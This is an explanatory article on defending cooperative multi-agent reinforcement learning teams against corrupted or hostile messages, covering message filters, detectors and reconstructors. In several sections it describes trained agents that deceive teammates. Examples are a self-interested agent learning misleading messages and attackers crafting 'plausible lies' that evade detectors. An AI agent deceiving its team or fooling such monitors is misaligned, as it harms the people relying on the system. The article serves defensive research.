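# Detecting and reconstructing corrupted messages in multi-agent reinforcement learning

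## How agents learn to communicate and how their messages get corrupted

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several software agents learn by trial and error how to act in a shared environment. Researchers apply it to robot swarms, traffic control and team strategy games. In its cooperative form, all agents receive the same reward, and each usually observes only part of the environment. Messages between agents can fill in some of what each one misses, and in many systems the agents learn what to send. But if a sender breaks down or turns hostile, its messages can mislead every agent that acts on them. One defence is a message filter, which checks incoming messages before the receiver acts on them. A detector flags suspect messages, and a reconstructor replaces them with an estimate of what an uncorrupted sender would have sent.

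### The decision process

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process with communication, or Dec-POMDP-Com. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, a study of attacks on learned messages, set it up as follows. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, and agent $i$ receives a partial observation of it. The agent's history $\tau_i$ holds everything it has observed and done so far. Three rules then determine what happens:

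- The message policy $\nu_i(m_i^{out} \mid \tau_i, m_i^{in})$ gives the probability of each message the agent might send, given its history and the messages that reached it.
- The communication protocol $C$ combines the outgoing messages of all agents into one incoming message $m_j^{in}$ for each receiver $j$.
- The action policy $p_i(a_i \mid \tau_i, m_i^{in})$ gives the probability of each action.

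The environment moves to a new state and gives the whole team a reward $R(s, a)$, which depends on the state $s$ and the joint action $a$. Training adjusts the policies to increase the expected team return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ (below 1) makes later rewards count for less. An honest message is one that the trained message policy would send given what the sender has observed. A corrupted message differs from the honest one because of a fault, noise or an attack.

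Messages do not appear in the reward in this formulation, so a corrupted message does its damage through what receivers do next. That includes the messages they send, since the message policy also takes incoming messages as input. To the receiver, a message is another observation, and *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) treats it that way. Some other formulations do penalize communication. For example, *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) adds a penalty for every message except the empty one.

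Agents can also inform each other indirectly, through actions that others observe, and *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) distinguishes this from direct communication. Xue and colleagues do not study indirect communication because, they argue, an attacker would have to behave so oddly that it would be easy to detect.

### Four ways to send and combine messages

Four methods recur in the tests of message filters.

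*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced CommNet, in which each agent broadcasts a vector of numbers and receives the average of the other agents' vectors. In a team of $J$ agents, if one sender's vector shifts by $\delta$, the average each receiver gets shifts by $\delta/(J-1)$. An error of a given size therefore has less effect in a larger team, but averaging doesn't limit how large $\delta$ can be.

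*TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018) splits each message into a signature, which encodes whom the message is for, and a value, which carries the content. The receiver computes a query vector from its internal state, compares it with every signature, and takes a weighted sum of the values, giving the best matches the most weight. Because senders write their own signatures, a hostile sender can try to increase its message's weight as well as falsify the content.

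**NDQ**, the method in *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions Via Communication Minimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), uses a neural network to compute the centre of a bell curve, then draws each message at random from that curve. Training favours messages that carry information about which action the receiver should choose and pushes the rest towards zero so that the system can drop them. On combat tasks in the video game StarCraft II, NDQ cut communication by more than 80% without losing performance.

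*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) introduces reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), in which an agent picks one symbol from a small fixed set. It chooses the symbol the same way it chooses an action. It estimates the return that would follow from each option (the option's Q-value) and normally takes the option with the highest estimate.

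### From a false message to a wrong action

The traffic junction, a test environment that Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced, illustrates the mechanism. Cars cross a grid along fixed routes, and at each step a car either moves forward one cell or stays put. The team loses 10 points for each collision. At every step, it also loses points for each car on the road, equal to 0.01 times the number of steps that car has spent there, which discourages cars from staying parked. Cars normally see only the 3×3 cells around them, and in one variant they see nothing and depend entirely on messages.

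In an example of that blind variant with invented but consistent numbers, car B is about to enter a crossing on a 19-step trip. Braking once extends the trip to 20 steps and loses about 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 points. Driving on has an expected loss of 10 points times the probability $p$ that another car enters the same cell. Car A is about to do so. An accurate message from A raises B's estimate of $p$ to 0.9, so B values gas at −9.0 and brake at −0.2, and it brakes. If A's message instead matches the ones cars send when they are far from the crossing, B's estimate falls to 0.01. B then values gas at −0.1 and brake at −0.2, so it drives on and the team loses 10 points.

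Because the break-even point is $p$ = 0.02, an attacker who wants a crash must lower B's estimate of $p$ from near certainty to below 2%. Making B brake at an empty crossing is easier, since it requires raising the estimate from 1% to 3%, but it does only 0.2 points of damage.

Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, also found that an attack can change an agent's actions without doing much harm. They studied teams of cars that shared their raw observations, and altered the messages sent to one car at a time, with full knowledge of that car's network. On the large map, with attacks on about three quarters of the time steps, the most damaging attack raised collisions from 0.14 to 22.0 per episode. Another attack changed the victim's action at every step it attacked but raised collisions only to 0.17, because it attacked when the choice of action hardly mattered.

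RIAL was much more robust on that map, with at most 0.67 collisions. This may be partly because the attacker could move a message by a distance of at most 1, while RIAL's symbols were points such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 2 apart. The attacker could distort a symbol but never replace it with another valid one, so the result is little evidence of how RIAL would perform against an attacker who could.

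In a StarCraft II team of three agents that communicated through NDQ, Xue and colleagues observed that false messages from one agent changed which action had the highest Q-value for a teammate, from the fourth option on its list to the second.

### Who corrupts messages

Radio links corrupt messages accidentally when they drop or garble data, which is why Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, test learned messages over lossy channels. An interceptor, such as the attacker in Standen and colleagues' experiments, deliberately changes messages in transit. An interceptor can alter the copy that reaches one receiver and leave the others intact. Standen and colleagues treat the injection of entirely new messages as a separate kind of attack.

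In Xue and colleagues' model, a compromised teammate computes its honest message $m^{out}$ as before, generates an adversarial vector $\delta$, and sends either the sum $m^{out} + \delta$ or a blend $(1-\omega)\,m^{out} + \omega\delta$. Training adjusts $\delta$ to minimize the team's return. The agent otherwise follows its old policies, so its behavior doesn't reveal the attack, and its teammates don't know which agent is compromised.

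How dangerous a bad sender is depends heavily on what its designer knew. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, distinguish four levels:

- **Faulty:** the messages are wrong but serve no goal.
- **Naive:** the attacker optimised its messages with knowledge of how the team encodes messages, combines them and acts on them, but makes no attempt to evade detection.
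- **Cautious:** the attacker also knows that some detector may exist, though not how it works, and keeps its messages within the range of normal ones.
- **Omniscient:** the attacker knows the deployed defence completely and optimises directly against it.

Faulty, naive and cautious senders are fixed attackers: their behaviour was settled without access to the filter. The omniscient sender is an adaptive attacker.

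Attackers do less damage when they try to stay inconspicuous. Mitchell and colleagues had six agents each view a small patch of a photograph and pool their messages to decide whether it showed an aeroplane or a car. With no filter, one faulty agent raised the others' loss (the error measure used in training) by 4.7%, a naive attacker by 578% and a cautious attacker by 62%. An omniscient attacker, which had optimised against a filter that was removed for this comparison, raised it by 34%.

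An agent can learn to send misleading messages without being trained to mislead. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained six cooperative agents to cover a grid as fast as possible, with a reward for each newly visited cell. They then replaced one agent with a self-interested one, which they trained only to maximise its own reward while the policies of the other five stayed frozen. It learned to send messages that steered the others away from cells it could take itself, and earned an average return of 103.7, compared with 45.5 when it could not send messages. The cooperative agents' average return fell from 67.1 to 45.6. It was 58.6 when the self-interested agent could not send messages, so the messages account for about 13 of the 21.5 points lost.

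Once the five cooperative agents could retrain against the self-interested one, their return recovered to 60.8 and its return dropped to 32.9. Blumenkamp and Prorok also trained an interpreter network to reconstruct an agent's observations from its messages. The network was much less accurate on the self-interested agent's messages than on cooperative ones, which suggests that the agent had changed its encoding. This is encouraging for detection, but the agent had no incentive in this experiment to hide the change.

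### Why learned messages are hard to check

Engineers can check a message whose format they designed. Sukhbaatar and colleagues give the example of robot soccer, where robots transmit their position and their proximity to the ball. A receiver could reject a position outside the pitch, or one that implies an impossible speed.

Foerster and colleagues note that agents learning to communicate start with no protocol and have to develop one. Das and colleagues chose continuous vectors over discrete tokens with human meanings, because tokens make training harder and no human needed to read the messages. To find out what CommNet's cars were transmitting, Sukhbaatar and colleagues had to run the junction with only two cars, record the vectors whenever one braked, and match clusters of vectors to places on the grid. They could tie three clusters to particular locations of the sender and to braking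 by the other car.

Honest messages also vary slightly, even from the same sender in the same situation. NDQ adds randomness to every message, so a check for an exact match would fail. It also treats near-zero content as "nothing worth sending", so an attacker who suppresses a warning produces a message that looks ordinary.

This last case is a plausible lie, which is a message that an honest sender could have sent in some other situation but that is false in this one. Car A's message at the crossing was also a plausible lie. The vector itself is normal, so the receiver could detect the lie only by using its own observations, its memory and the other agents' messages.

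*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) replaces learned vectors with symbolic messages that are meant to survive transmission errors and remain readable. Corruption remains a problem for teams that keep neural messages, and Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lists robustness under realistic communication conditions as a research gap.

### How to measure a detector

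Without a rule for valid messages, a detector can only give each message a score for how abnormal it looks and flag those above a threshold. Four standard measures describe how well it does so:

- The **detection rate** is the share of corrupted messages that the detector flags.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of honest messages that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged messages that really are corrupted.
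- **AUC**, the area under the curve, summarises all thresholds at once. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a random corrupted message scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Precision, unlike the other three measures, depends on how common corruption is. Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If one message in four is corrupted, as when one of a receiver's four teammates is permanently hostile, then 10,000 messages yield 2,375 correct flags and 375 false alarms, a precision of 86%. If only one in a hundred is corrupted, the same detector yields 95 correct flags and 495 false alarms. Precision is then 16%, so most of the messages the reconstructor overwrites are uncorrupted.

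A high AUC can hide the same problem because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. All four measures also count messages without regard to consequences, which only the team return reflects. A missed lie that causes a crash at the junction therefore counts the same as one that causes a 0.2-point delay for a car.

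## A detector and a reconstructor trained on simulated attacks

A neural network can learn to repair corrupted messages if it is trained on enough of them paired with the honest originals, even though nobody can write down a rule for valid learned messages. Simulation easily produces such pairs, and the best-known message filter depends on them. Xue and colleagues train a team, then an attacker that misleads it, and finally a detector and a reconstructor that learn from the attacker's messages.

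### The order of training

The procedure has four stages:

1. The team learns its message and action policies with CommNet, TarMAC or NDQ, with no attacker present.
2. Xue and colleagues pick one agent at random and train an extra network that corrupts its messages.
3. They freeze that network, which goes on sending corrupted messages but no longer learns.
4. They train the filter while the frozen attacker keeps working.

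Random noise would be a simpler source of corrupted messages than a trained attacker, but less useful for training the filter. Xue and colleagues tested the attack on a CommNet team of three predators that had to close in on prey in pairs. Early in the attacker's training, when its output was close to noise, the team's return hardly changed. By the end of training, the return had dropped by 40% in one version of the game and 33% in another. They stopped training the attacker once the return reached a preset level, so the filter learned from a single attacker at a fixed strength.

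### The simulated attacker

The attacker is a small network with three layers of 64 units. Its inputs are the compromised agent's history, the messages that agent received and the honest message it was about to send. The network outputs the centre of a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve) of fixed width, and the attacker draws its adversarial vector $\delta$ from that distribution. This randomness lets the attacker try variations and learn which ones hurt the team.

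It learns from those trials by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general method for training policies in limited steps that *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced. After each choice, PPO needs an advantage $A$, which estimates how much better things went than expected. For the attacker, Xue and colleagues use

$$A = -r + V(e') - V(e),$$

where $r$ is the team's reward at that step. $V(e)$ is a second network's prediction of the team's remaining return with the sign reversed, before the step, and $V(e')$ is the same prediction after it. Suppose the attacker expects the team to lose 3 more points, so $V(e) = 3$. It sends a lie, two cars crash for a loss of 10, and the prediction for the rest of the episode is now 2.5. The advantage is 10 + 2.5 − 3 = 9.5, and PPO makes that lie more likely in similar situations.

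The ratio $\rho$ measures how much more likely a choice has become. It is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the choice under the new policy divided by that under the old one. Maximising $\rho A$, where $A$ is the advantage, would let a single lucky batch of episodes change the policy drastically. PPO therefore maximises the smaller of $\rho A$ and a clipped version, in which $\rho$ is kept between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Xue and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.5. With an advantage of 2, raising $\rho$ from 1 to 1.5 increases the term from 2 to 3, but raising it further to 1.8 adds nothing. If the advantage is −2 and $\rho$ has risen to 1.8, the smaller value is the unclipped −3.6, so lowering $\rho$ still increases the objective.

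The attacker's full objective adds a penalty for straying from the honest message:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{attacker}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A)\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert m^{out} - m^{adv} \rVert^2\big]$$

Here $m^{out}$ is the honest message, $m^{adv}$ is the one the attacker sends, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over recorded steps. The penalty is meant to keep the attack inconspicuous, but it is weak at $\alpha$ = 0.001. A message 10 units from the honest one incurs a penalty of 0.1, while a crash at the traffic junction is worth about 10 to the attacker. Standen and colleagues, by contrast, set a hard limit on how far their attackers' messages could be from the honest ones.

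Distance is also a doubtful measure of how suspicious a message looks. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) point out that replacing one word in a sentence can move its numerical encoding a long way while the sentence still reads normally. A penalty on distance therefore pushes the simulated attacker towards small distortions and away from some of the false messages that would be hardest to spot.

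### One message through the filter

In the detailed design by Xue and colleagues, the filter repairs each sender's message separately before the communication protocol combines them, although their overview describes it as repairing the combined message that reaches a receiver. Filtering first helps because averaging would mix the attacker's distortion with the other senders' content. The filter has to run at the receiver or on a trusted relay, since a hostile sender could bypass a filter of its own.

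The detector takes one message at a time and outputs a probability that it needs repair. The filter flags the message at random with that probability rather than applying a fixed threshold, so a message with a score of 0.92 passes unchanged 8 times in 100. The reconstructor then takes each flagged message individually and outputs a substitute of the same length. The protocol combines the substitutes with the messages that passed.

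In this example with invented numbers, four cars, A to D, communicate through CommNet with messages of three numbers each. Car A is hostile, and its attacker now consistently adds roughly (−1.5, 0.9, 0) to A's honest message. Car C is honest, but the detector happens to flag it.

| Step | Car A (hostile) | Car C (honest) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest message | (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.2, −0.4) |
| Vector the attacker adds | (−1.6, 1.0, 0.1) | none |
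| Message sent | (−0.8, 0.7, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.2, −0.4) |
| Detector's probability | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Result of the draw | flagged | flagged (false alarm) |
| Reconstructor's output | (0.7, −0.2, 0.6) | (0.12, 0.19, −0.38) |
| Squared error of the output | 0.03 | 0.0009 |

Car D sends (0.3, 0.4, 0.2), and the detector lets it through. Car B should have received the average of three honest messages, (0.4, 0.1, 0.1). Without the filter it would have received about (−0.13, 0.43, 0.13), and with the filter it gets (0.37, 0.13, 0.14). The repair of A's message is imperfect because the reconstructor has learned the attacker's usual offset but cannot predict the random part of this draw.

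### The filter's objective

Xue and colleagues train both modules by maximising one expression with three terms:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{filter}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \min(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i)\Big] + \beta_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{y} \cdot \log h(m)\big] - \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \hat{m} - g(m) \rVert^2\big]$$

Here, $h$ is the detector, $g$ is the reconstructor, $m$ is the received message and $\hat{m}$ is the original message. The label $\hat{y}$ indicates whether the attacker tampered with the message. The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both 0.001.

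The first term is PPO again, this time with the team's reward counted positively. It reinforces the detector's decisions to flag or pass each message. If flagging A's message leads to a better episode than the filter's value network predicted, flagging similar messages becomes more likely. Because the detector is trained on the team's return, it can learn to pass corrupted messages when they are harmless or when repairing them would do more damage than the corruption.

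The middle term is the cross-entropy, a standard score for predicted probabilities. For an attacked message, it is the logarithm of the probability that the detector assigned to "attacked". For A's message that is log 0.92, or −0.08; a probability of only 0.05 would have scored −3.0. Xue and colleagues add this term because trial and error alone tends to get stuck in poor solutions when the space of possible messages is large. This might happen because an untrained reconstructor outputs nonsense, so every early flag hurts the team, and a detector trained on the return alone could learn never to flag anything.

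The last term is the squared error between the honest original and the reconstructor's output. Only this term trains the reconstructor, since the ratio $\rho_i$ in the PPO term involves only the detector's probabilities. The reconstructor therefore never learns which errors matter to the receiver. An error of 0.1 counts the same whether it leaves car B's choice unchanged or changes it from brake to gas. The weight $\beta_2$ hardly matters, because no other term trains the reconstructor.

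### Why the reconstructor also trains on honest messages

False alarms are unavoidable when the detector draws at random, so Xue and colleagues also train the reconstructor on honest messages, for which the correct output is the input itself. A reconstructor trained only on attacked messages would not learn to leave honest ones unchanged. In the example, it would subtract the attacker's offset from C's honest message and turn (0.1, 0.2, −0.4) into (1.6, −0.7, −0.4). The squared error would be 3.06, nearly as large as the 3.57 that the attacker caused in A's message.

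A single reconstructor can leave honest messages unchanged and repair attacked ones only if the two kinds occupy different regions of the message space. The output that minimizes expected squared error is the average of the honest originals that could have produced the received vector, weighted by their probability. Where nearly all vectors come from honest senders, that average is close to the received vector itself. Where nearly all come from the attacker, it is close to the received vector minus the attacker's offset. Where the two kinds overlap, the output falls between these values and is slightly wrong for both.

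Win rates measured without any attack suggest that false alarms reduce performance slightly. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) added R-MACRL, the population-trained version of the filter, to two other communication methods on four tasks each. The win rate fell in six of the eight combinations and rose in two, for an average loss of half a percentage point. The largest drop was from 87.4% to 84.9%. On one StarCraft II task, the rate fell from 81.2% to 80.9%, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the filter altering correct messages. They give no margins of error and were testing a rival defence of their own, so the smaller differences may mean little.

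### What the training setup takes for granted

The labels $\hat{y}$ and the originals $\hat{m}$ are available in simulation because the experimenter runs both the honest sender and the attacker. A deployed team receives a vector without a label or any record of what an uncompromised sender would have transmitted, so it can't compute the middle and last terms of the objective on real attacks. The filter therefore has to learn about corruption from simulated attacks.

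Training on simulated attacks also fits the detector to the simulator's rate of corruption. In a team of three with one permanently hostile agent, a third of all messages are corrupted. If corruption is much rarer in deployment, the detector's scores will be too high and its precision will fall. Training on honest messages makes the extra false alarms less harmful, which is another reason the design needs it.

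Xue and colleagues also assume that hostile agents don't coordinate with each other, since coordinating might expose them. They call their attacker "black-box" because it has no access to the parameters of the networks it targets. They consider full access unrealistic in many cases. Sun and colleagues object that learned filters of this kind have no guarantee, especially once the attacker adapts. Xue and colleagues themselves say that a single filter becomes brittle when the attacker adapts.

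Both modules take only the message as input. They don't use the receiver's observations, its memory, the other agents' messages or the sender's identity. Xue and colleagues note that a hostile agent can behave well for a while to seem trustworthy. That tactic doesn't work on a filter without memory, because past good behaviour has no effect on how it treats a new message. The drawback is that past bad behaviour has no effect either. If the detector has flagged car A at each of the last twenty steps, A's next message still gets the same score as an identical one from a car that it has never flagged.

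### An added offset and a wholesale replacement

Reconstructing the original from the corrupted message alone is easiest when the attacker always adds the same vector. The reconstructor learns that vector and subtracts it, which recovers the original exactly, however large the offset. A very large offset even helps, because it moves attacked messages far from unaltered ones and makes them easy to flag.

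Attackers in this framework add some randomness, so even the best possible reconstructor makes some error. Suppose the honest values of a single number in the message have variance $s^2$, and the attacker adds an independent random value with constant mean and variance $\lambda$. If both are Gaussian, the best reconstructor still loses a share $\lambda/(s^2+\lambda)$ of the honest variance. With $s^2 = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that share is about 9%, which most receivers could probably tolerate.

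The picture changes if the attacker sends the blend $(1-\omega)\,m^{out} + \omega\delta$ instead of the sum. The honest part shrinks as $\omega$ grows, while the random part grows. The share of honest variation that no reconstructor can recover becomes

$$\frac{\omega^2\lambda}{(1-\omega)^2 s^2 + \omega^2\lambda}.$$

With the same variances, the loss is under 1% at $\omega$ = 0.2, 9% at $\omega$ = 0.5 and 62% at $\omega$ = 0.8. At $\omega$ = 1 the attacker has replaced the message entirely and the loss is 100%. The best output there is the average honest message, which gives the receiver no information about the current situation.

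An attacker can do this without the blend. It knows the honest message before it chooses $\delta$, so it can set $\delta$ to the difference between the message it prefers and the honest one. Suppose that in the invented example, cars far from the crossing send (−0.6, 0.4, 0.1). The hostile car A can produce this vector by adding (−1.4, 0.7, −0.4) to its honest warning. The squared distance is 2.61, less than the 3.57 of the crude offset above, so the attacker's own training would penalize this lie less.

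The corrupted message is plausible, so both the detector and the reconstructor fail on it. The detector must give A's vector the same score as an identical vector from a car that really is far away. If nine in ten such vectors in training come from uncorrupted messages, the best score is a 10% probability of corruption, and the filter usually lets the message through. When the filter does flag it, the reconstructor's best output is a weighted average of 90% the received message and 10% A's true warning, or (−0.46, 0.33, 0.14). Car B still interprets this as a distant car and drives on.

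An implausible replacement, such as a random vector, is a milder problem because the detector can learn to flag it if honest senders never produce anything similar. This protects the team from the false content, but the reconstructor still has no information from which to recover the true content.

The same is true of discrete symbols, such as RIAL's. A receiver can undo a small shift without a trained reconstructor by moving the vector to the nearest valid symbol. This fails if the attacker has swapped one valid symbol for another, because the nearest valid symbol is then the false one.

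Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, object to Xue and colleagues' whole strategy. They call correcting messages "not quite practical" because a useful message contains something the receiver didn't know, and an attacker may replace it outright. They instead use a classifier that checks each message against the receiver's observation and memory, then reduce the influence of messages it rates as unreliable without trying to repair them. An agent that has already searched a spot and found nothing can then discount a message that the target is there. But they concede that judging a message remains hard when it carries information the receiver can't get elsewhere.

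Xue and colleagues label a message malicious if the attacker tampered with it, but Yu and colleagues also change the labels, training their classifier to treat a message as reliable if it favours the action the receiver would most likely have chosen without an attack. A tampered message can therefore count as reliable and an honest one as unreliable. This avoids wasting effort on harmless tampering, though the labels again come from simulation, where the experimenter can see which action the receiver would have taken without the attack.

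The objection is right about plausible lies but not about repair in general, because some attackers leave traces. In the StarCraft II example where false messages changed a teammate's preferred action, Xue and colleagues compared the original, attacked and repaired messages that the two honest agents received. The attacked messages were quite different from the originals, and the repaired ones were closer. With the filter in place, the misled teammate returned to its original choice. This is one situation in one game, and the attacker had no incentive to erase the traces the reconstructor used. A plausible lie leaves no such traces, so other designs predict the message from what the receiver already knows.

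### What the extra stages cost

*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* criticises a group of defences that includes this filter, because they typically add communication stages and so require more resources to train and deploy. Ma and colleagues similarly object that such methods add processing for abnormal messages but leave the communication policy itself as vulnerable as before. Xue and colleagues are not known to have replied to either criticism.

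The filter needs two more rounds of reinforcement learning after the team has finished its own, and the attacker produced along the way has no use outside this team. Standen and colleagues note that attackers trained by reinforcement learning can require much more time and computation than simpler attacks, and that each one works only against a specific environment or system. A new task or message policy would presumably require repeating both rounds.

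The argument about deployment is weaker. The detector and the reconstructor are the same size as the attacker network, so for messages of 64 numbers they would together have roughly 20,000 to 30,000 parameters. *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* reports sizes from about 47,000 to 827,000 parameters for five communication methods, which don't include Xue and colleagues' filter. The filter would add noticeably to the smallest of these but very little to the largest. The symbolic messages that the paper proposes as a replacement were the slowest of the five, at 1.99 seconds per complete interaction against 1.36 to 1.66 for the others, though caching reduced their time to 1.39 seconds.

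The criticised defences also differ in how much work they require during training and at each decision. Sun and colleagues' method needs no simulated attacker. Its receiver chooses an action from each small subset of its messages, then takes the majority choice. With ten agents and subsets of two messages, the receiver runs its action policy 36 times per decision. Xue and colleagues' receiver runs its action policy once, after running a small detector on each message and the reconstructor on each flagged message.

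## Predicting a message from what the receiver already knows

A filter that reads only the message can't catch a plausible lie, but the receiver usually has other information. Car B may have seen car A a moment ago, or a third car may report traffic where A reports none. Several designs use this information to judge a message, and some use it to estimate what an honest sender would have sent.

### Messages that should agree

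Nearby agents observe overlapping parts of their environment, so their messages should partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues train a filter to predict, from the agents' positions, how much their messages should agree. The filter then lowers the influence of senders whose messages don't fit that prediction.

In this system, each sender runs its observation $o_i$ through an encoder, a network that compresses it into a Gaussian distribution over a short latent vector $z_i$. The message consists of the mean and standard deviation for each number in $z_i$. A decoder network learns to reconstruct the observation from $z_i$, which forces the encoder to keep as much information as it can.

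An ordinary autoencoder of this type treats each agent's latent vector as independent of the others. Mitchell and colleagues instead give all agents within communication range a joint distribution:

$$P(Z \mid X) = \mathcal{N}(0, K(X))$$

Here $Z$ holds the agents' latent vectors, $X$ holds their positions, and $K$ is the covariance matrix. This is a Gaussian process, a model in which the values at any set of locations are jointly Gaussian. Every agent's latent vector has the same variance wherever the agent is. A neural network computes the covariance between two agents' vectors from the agents' relative position alone. The network can learn a strong correlation for two drones whose camera views overlap.

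This construction guarantees a valid covariance matrix only for pairs of agents. With three or more, the pairwise values can be inconsistent, for example if A matches B and B matches C but A is the opposite of C. Mitchell and colleagues train on pairs and report that the matrices for larger groups become valid for almost all inputs once training converges.

The filter considers three hypotheses about each sender:

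- **Truth:** its latent vector comes from the joint distribution, so it correlates with its neighbours' vectors as their positions predict.
- **Plausible lie:** its vector has the same distribution as an honest one but is independent of everyone else's.
- **Implausible lie:** its vector comes from a uniform distribution, which includes vectors that no honest sender would produce.

A joint hypothesis $h$ assigns one of these to every agent in range. The filter scores it by

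$$\log P(O \mid X, h) \approx -D_{KL}\big(Q(Z \mid O)\,\|\,P(Z \mid X, h)\big) + C,$$

where $O$ stands for the agents' observations and $Q$ is the distribution that the messages describe. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and $C$ is the same for every hypothesis. The approximation ignores the encoder's own error, on the assumption that it is about equal under all hypotheses. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this is harder to justify for implausible lies.

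Bayes' rule then combines the scores with a prior probability for each hypothesis. The confidence weight of sender $j$ is the total probability of all joint hypotheses in which $j$ tells the truth:

$$c(j) = \sum_{h:\ j\ \text{truthful}} P(h \mid O, X)$$

Six agents allow $3^6 = 729$ joint hypotheses. If the designer assumes at most one liar, only 13 remain.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the correlation. Suppose the latent vector is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and messages contain its exact value. The receiver's own value is 1. The prior probability is 95% that a message is true and 5% that it is a plausible lie, with implausible lies ignored.

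| Message | Correlation with receiver's value | Density if true | Density if a plausible lie | Confidence weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 98% |
| −1 | 0.9 | 0.00007 | 0.24 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 96% |
| −1 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 93% |

The message −1 loses nearly all its weight at a correlation of 0.9, because it contradicts what the receiver sees, but keeps 93% of it at a correlation of 0.3, because honest senders' messages often differ that much from the receiver's observation.

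The receiver multiplies each message's contribution by a confidence weight, then adds the contributions. Mitchell and colleagues set the priors in their image-classification test so that honest senders got an average weight of 0.9. Honest messages therefore lose about a tenth of their influence even when every sender is honest.

The filter uses only the current time step, so a sender's record doesn't affect its weight. It also doesn't check whether senders act consistently with their reports. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding both features. The receiver must know each sender's relative position from a source the sender can't falsify, since a hostile sender could otherwise claim a position that makes its false message plausible.

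The model also restricts what agents can send. For their grid-coverage task, Mitchell and colleagues first trained a team and recorded its observations and positions, then trained the encoder and the Gaussian process on these records. They then froze the encoder and retrained the team from scratch. A team that already communicates through CommNet or NDQ would have to change its message format and retrain.

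### The replacement this model would permit

Mitchell and colleagues' filter reduces a message's weight but never replaces the message. The following derivation, which is not part of their method, extends their model to show that the covariance matrix contains the information needed to reconstruct a message.

Let $z_s$ be the latent vector of a suspect sender, and let $z_c$ hold the receiver's own vector and those of the senders it trusts. Write $K_{sc}$ for the covariance between $z_s$ and $z_c$, with $K_{ss}$ and $K_{cc}$ for the covariance within each. Now look for a matrix $A$ such that the remainder $z_s - A z_c$ has no correlation with $z_c$. This requires $K_{sc} - A K_{cc} = 0$, so $A = K_{sc}K_{cc}^{-1}$. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero correlation implies independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever $z_c$ is. The best estimate of the suspect's honest vector is therefore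 the conditional mean

$$\hat z_s = K_{sc}K_{cc}^{-1} z_c,$$

and its error has covariance $K_{ss} - K_{sc}K_{cc}^{-1}K_{cs}$, where $K_{cs}$ is the transpose of $K_{sc}$.

The receiver doesn't know $z_c$ exactly, because each message describes a distribution with means $\mu_c$ and variances $S_c$. Averaging over that uncertainty puts $\mu_c$ in place of $z_c$ in the estimate and adds $A S_c A^\top$ to the error covariance, so more uncertain messages from trusted neighbours can make the replacement more uncertain.

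Giving a message weight 0 has the same effect as replacing its latent vector with zero, because the receiver applies a linear transformation to each latent vector before adding it to the sum. Zero is the average of all honest vectors, so it is the best guess for a receiver with no context. In the example with correlation 0.9, the receiver's own value of 1 implies that the sender's honest value is probably near 0.9, but a filter that down-weights the message in effect uses a number close to 0. The expected squared error would be 1 with the value 0 and 0.19 with the conditional mean of 0.9.

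A complete reconstructor would weight the two possibilities by their probabilities. If the message is true with probability $c$, the expected honest vector is $c\,\mu_s + (1-c)\,\hat z_s$, where $\mu_s$ is the mean the suspect reported. For the contradictory message of −1, this gives 0.89. When several senders might be lying, the receiver would have to compute $\hat z_s$ separately for each joint hypothesis about which ones are lying, using only the senders assumed truthful under it, and average the results.

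### Judging a message by the action it favours

Two messages can differ greatly and still lead the receiver to do the same thing. Yu and colleagues therefore build their reliability classifier around actions. The receiver keeps a memory vector $h$, and one network turns it into a score for each possible action. A second network turns each message $m_j$, together with the receiver's current observation $o$, into additional scores. The total is

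$$v = f_B(h) + \sum_j w_j\, f_M(o, m_j),$$

and the receiver chooses action $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{v[k]}$. The weight $w_j$, between 0 and 1, is the classifier's estimate that message $j$ is reliable, given $h$, $o$ and $m_j$. Because each message contributes a separate term, the receiver can reduce one without distorting the rest. Yu and colleagues prove that raising $w_j$ always makes the action that message $j$ favours most more likely.

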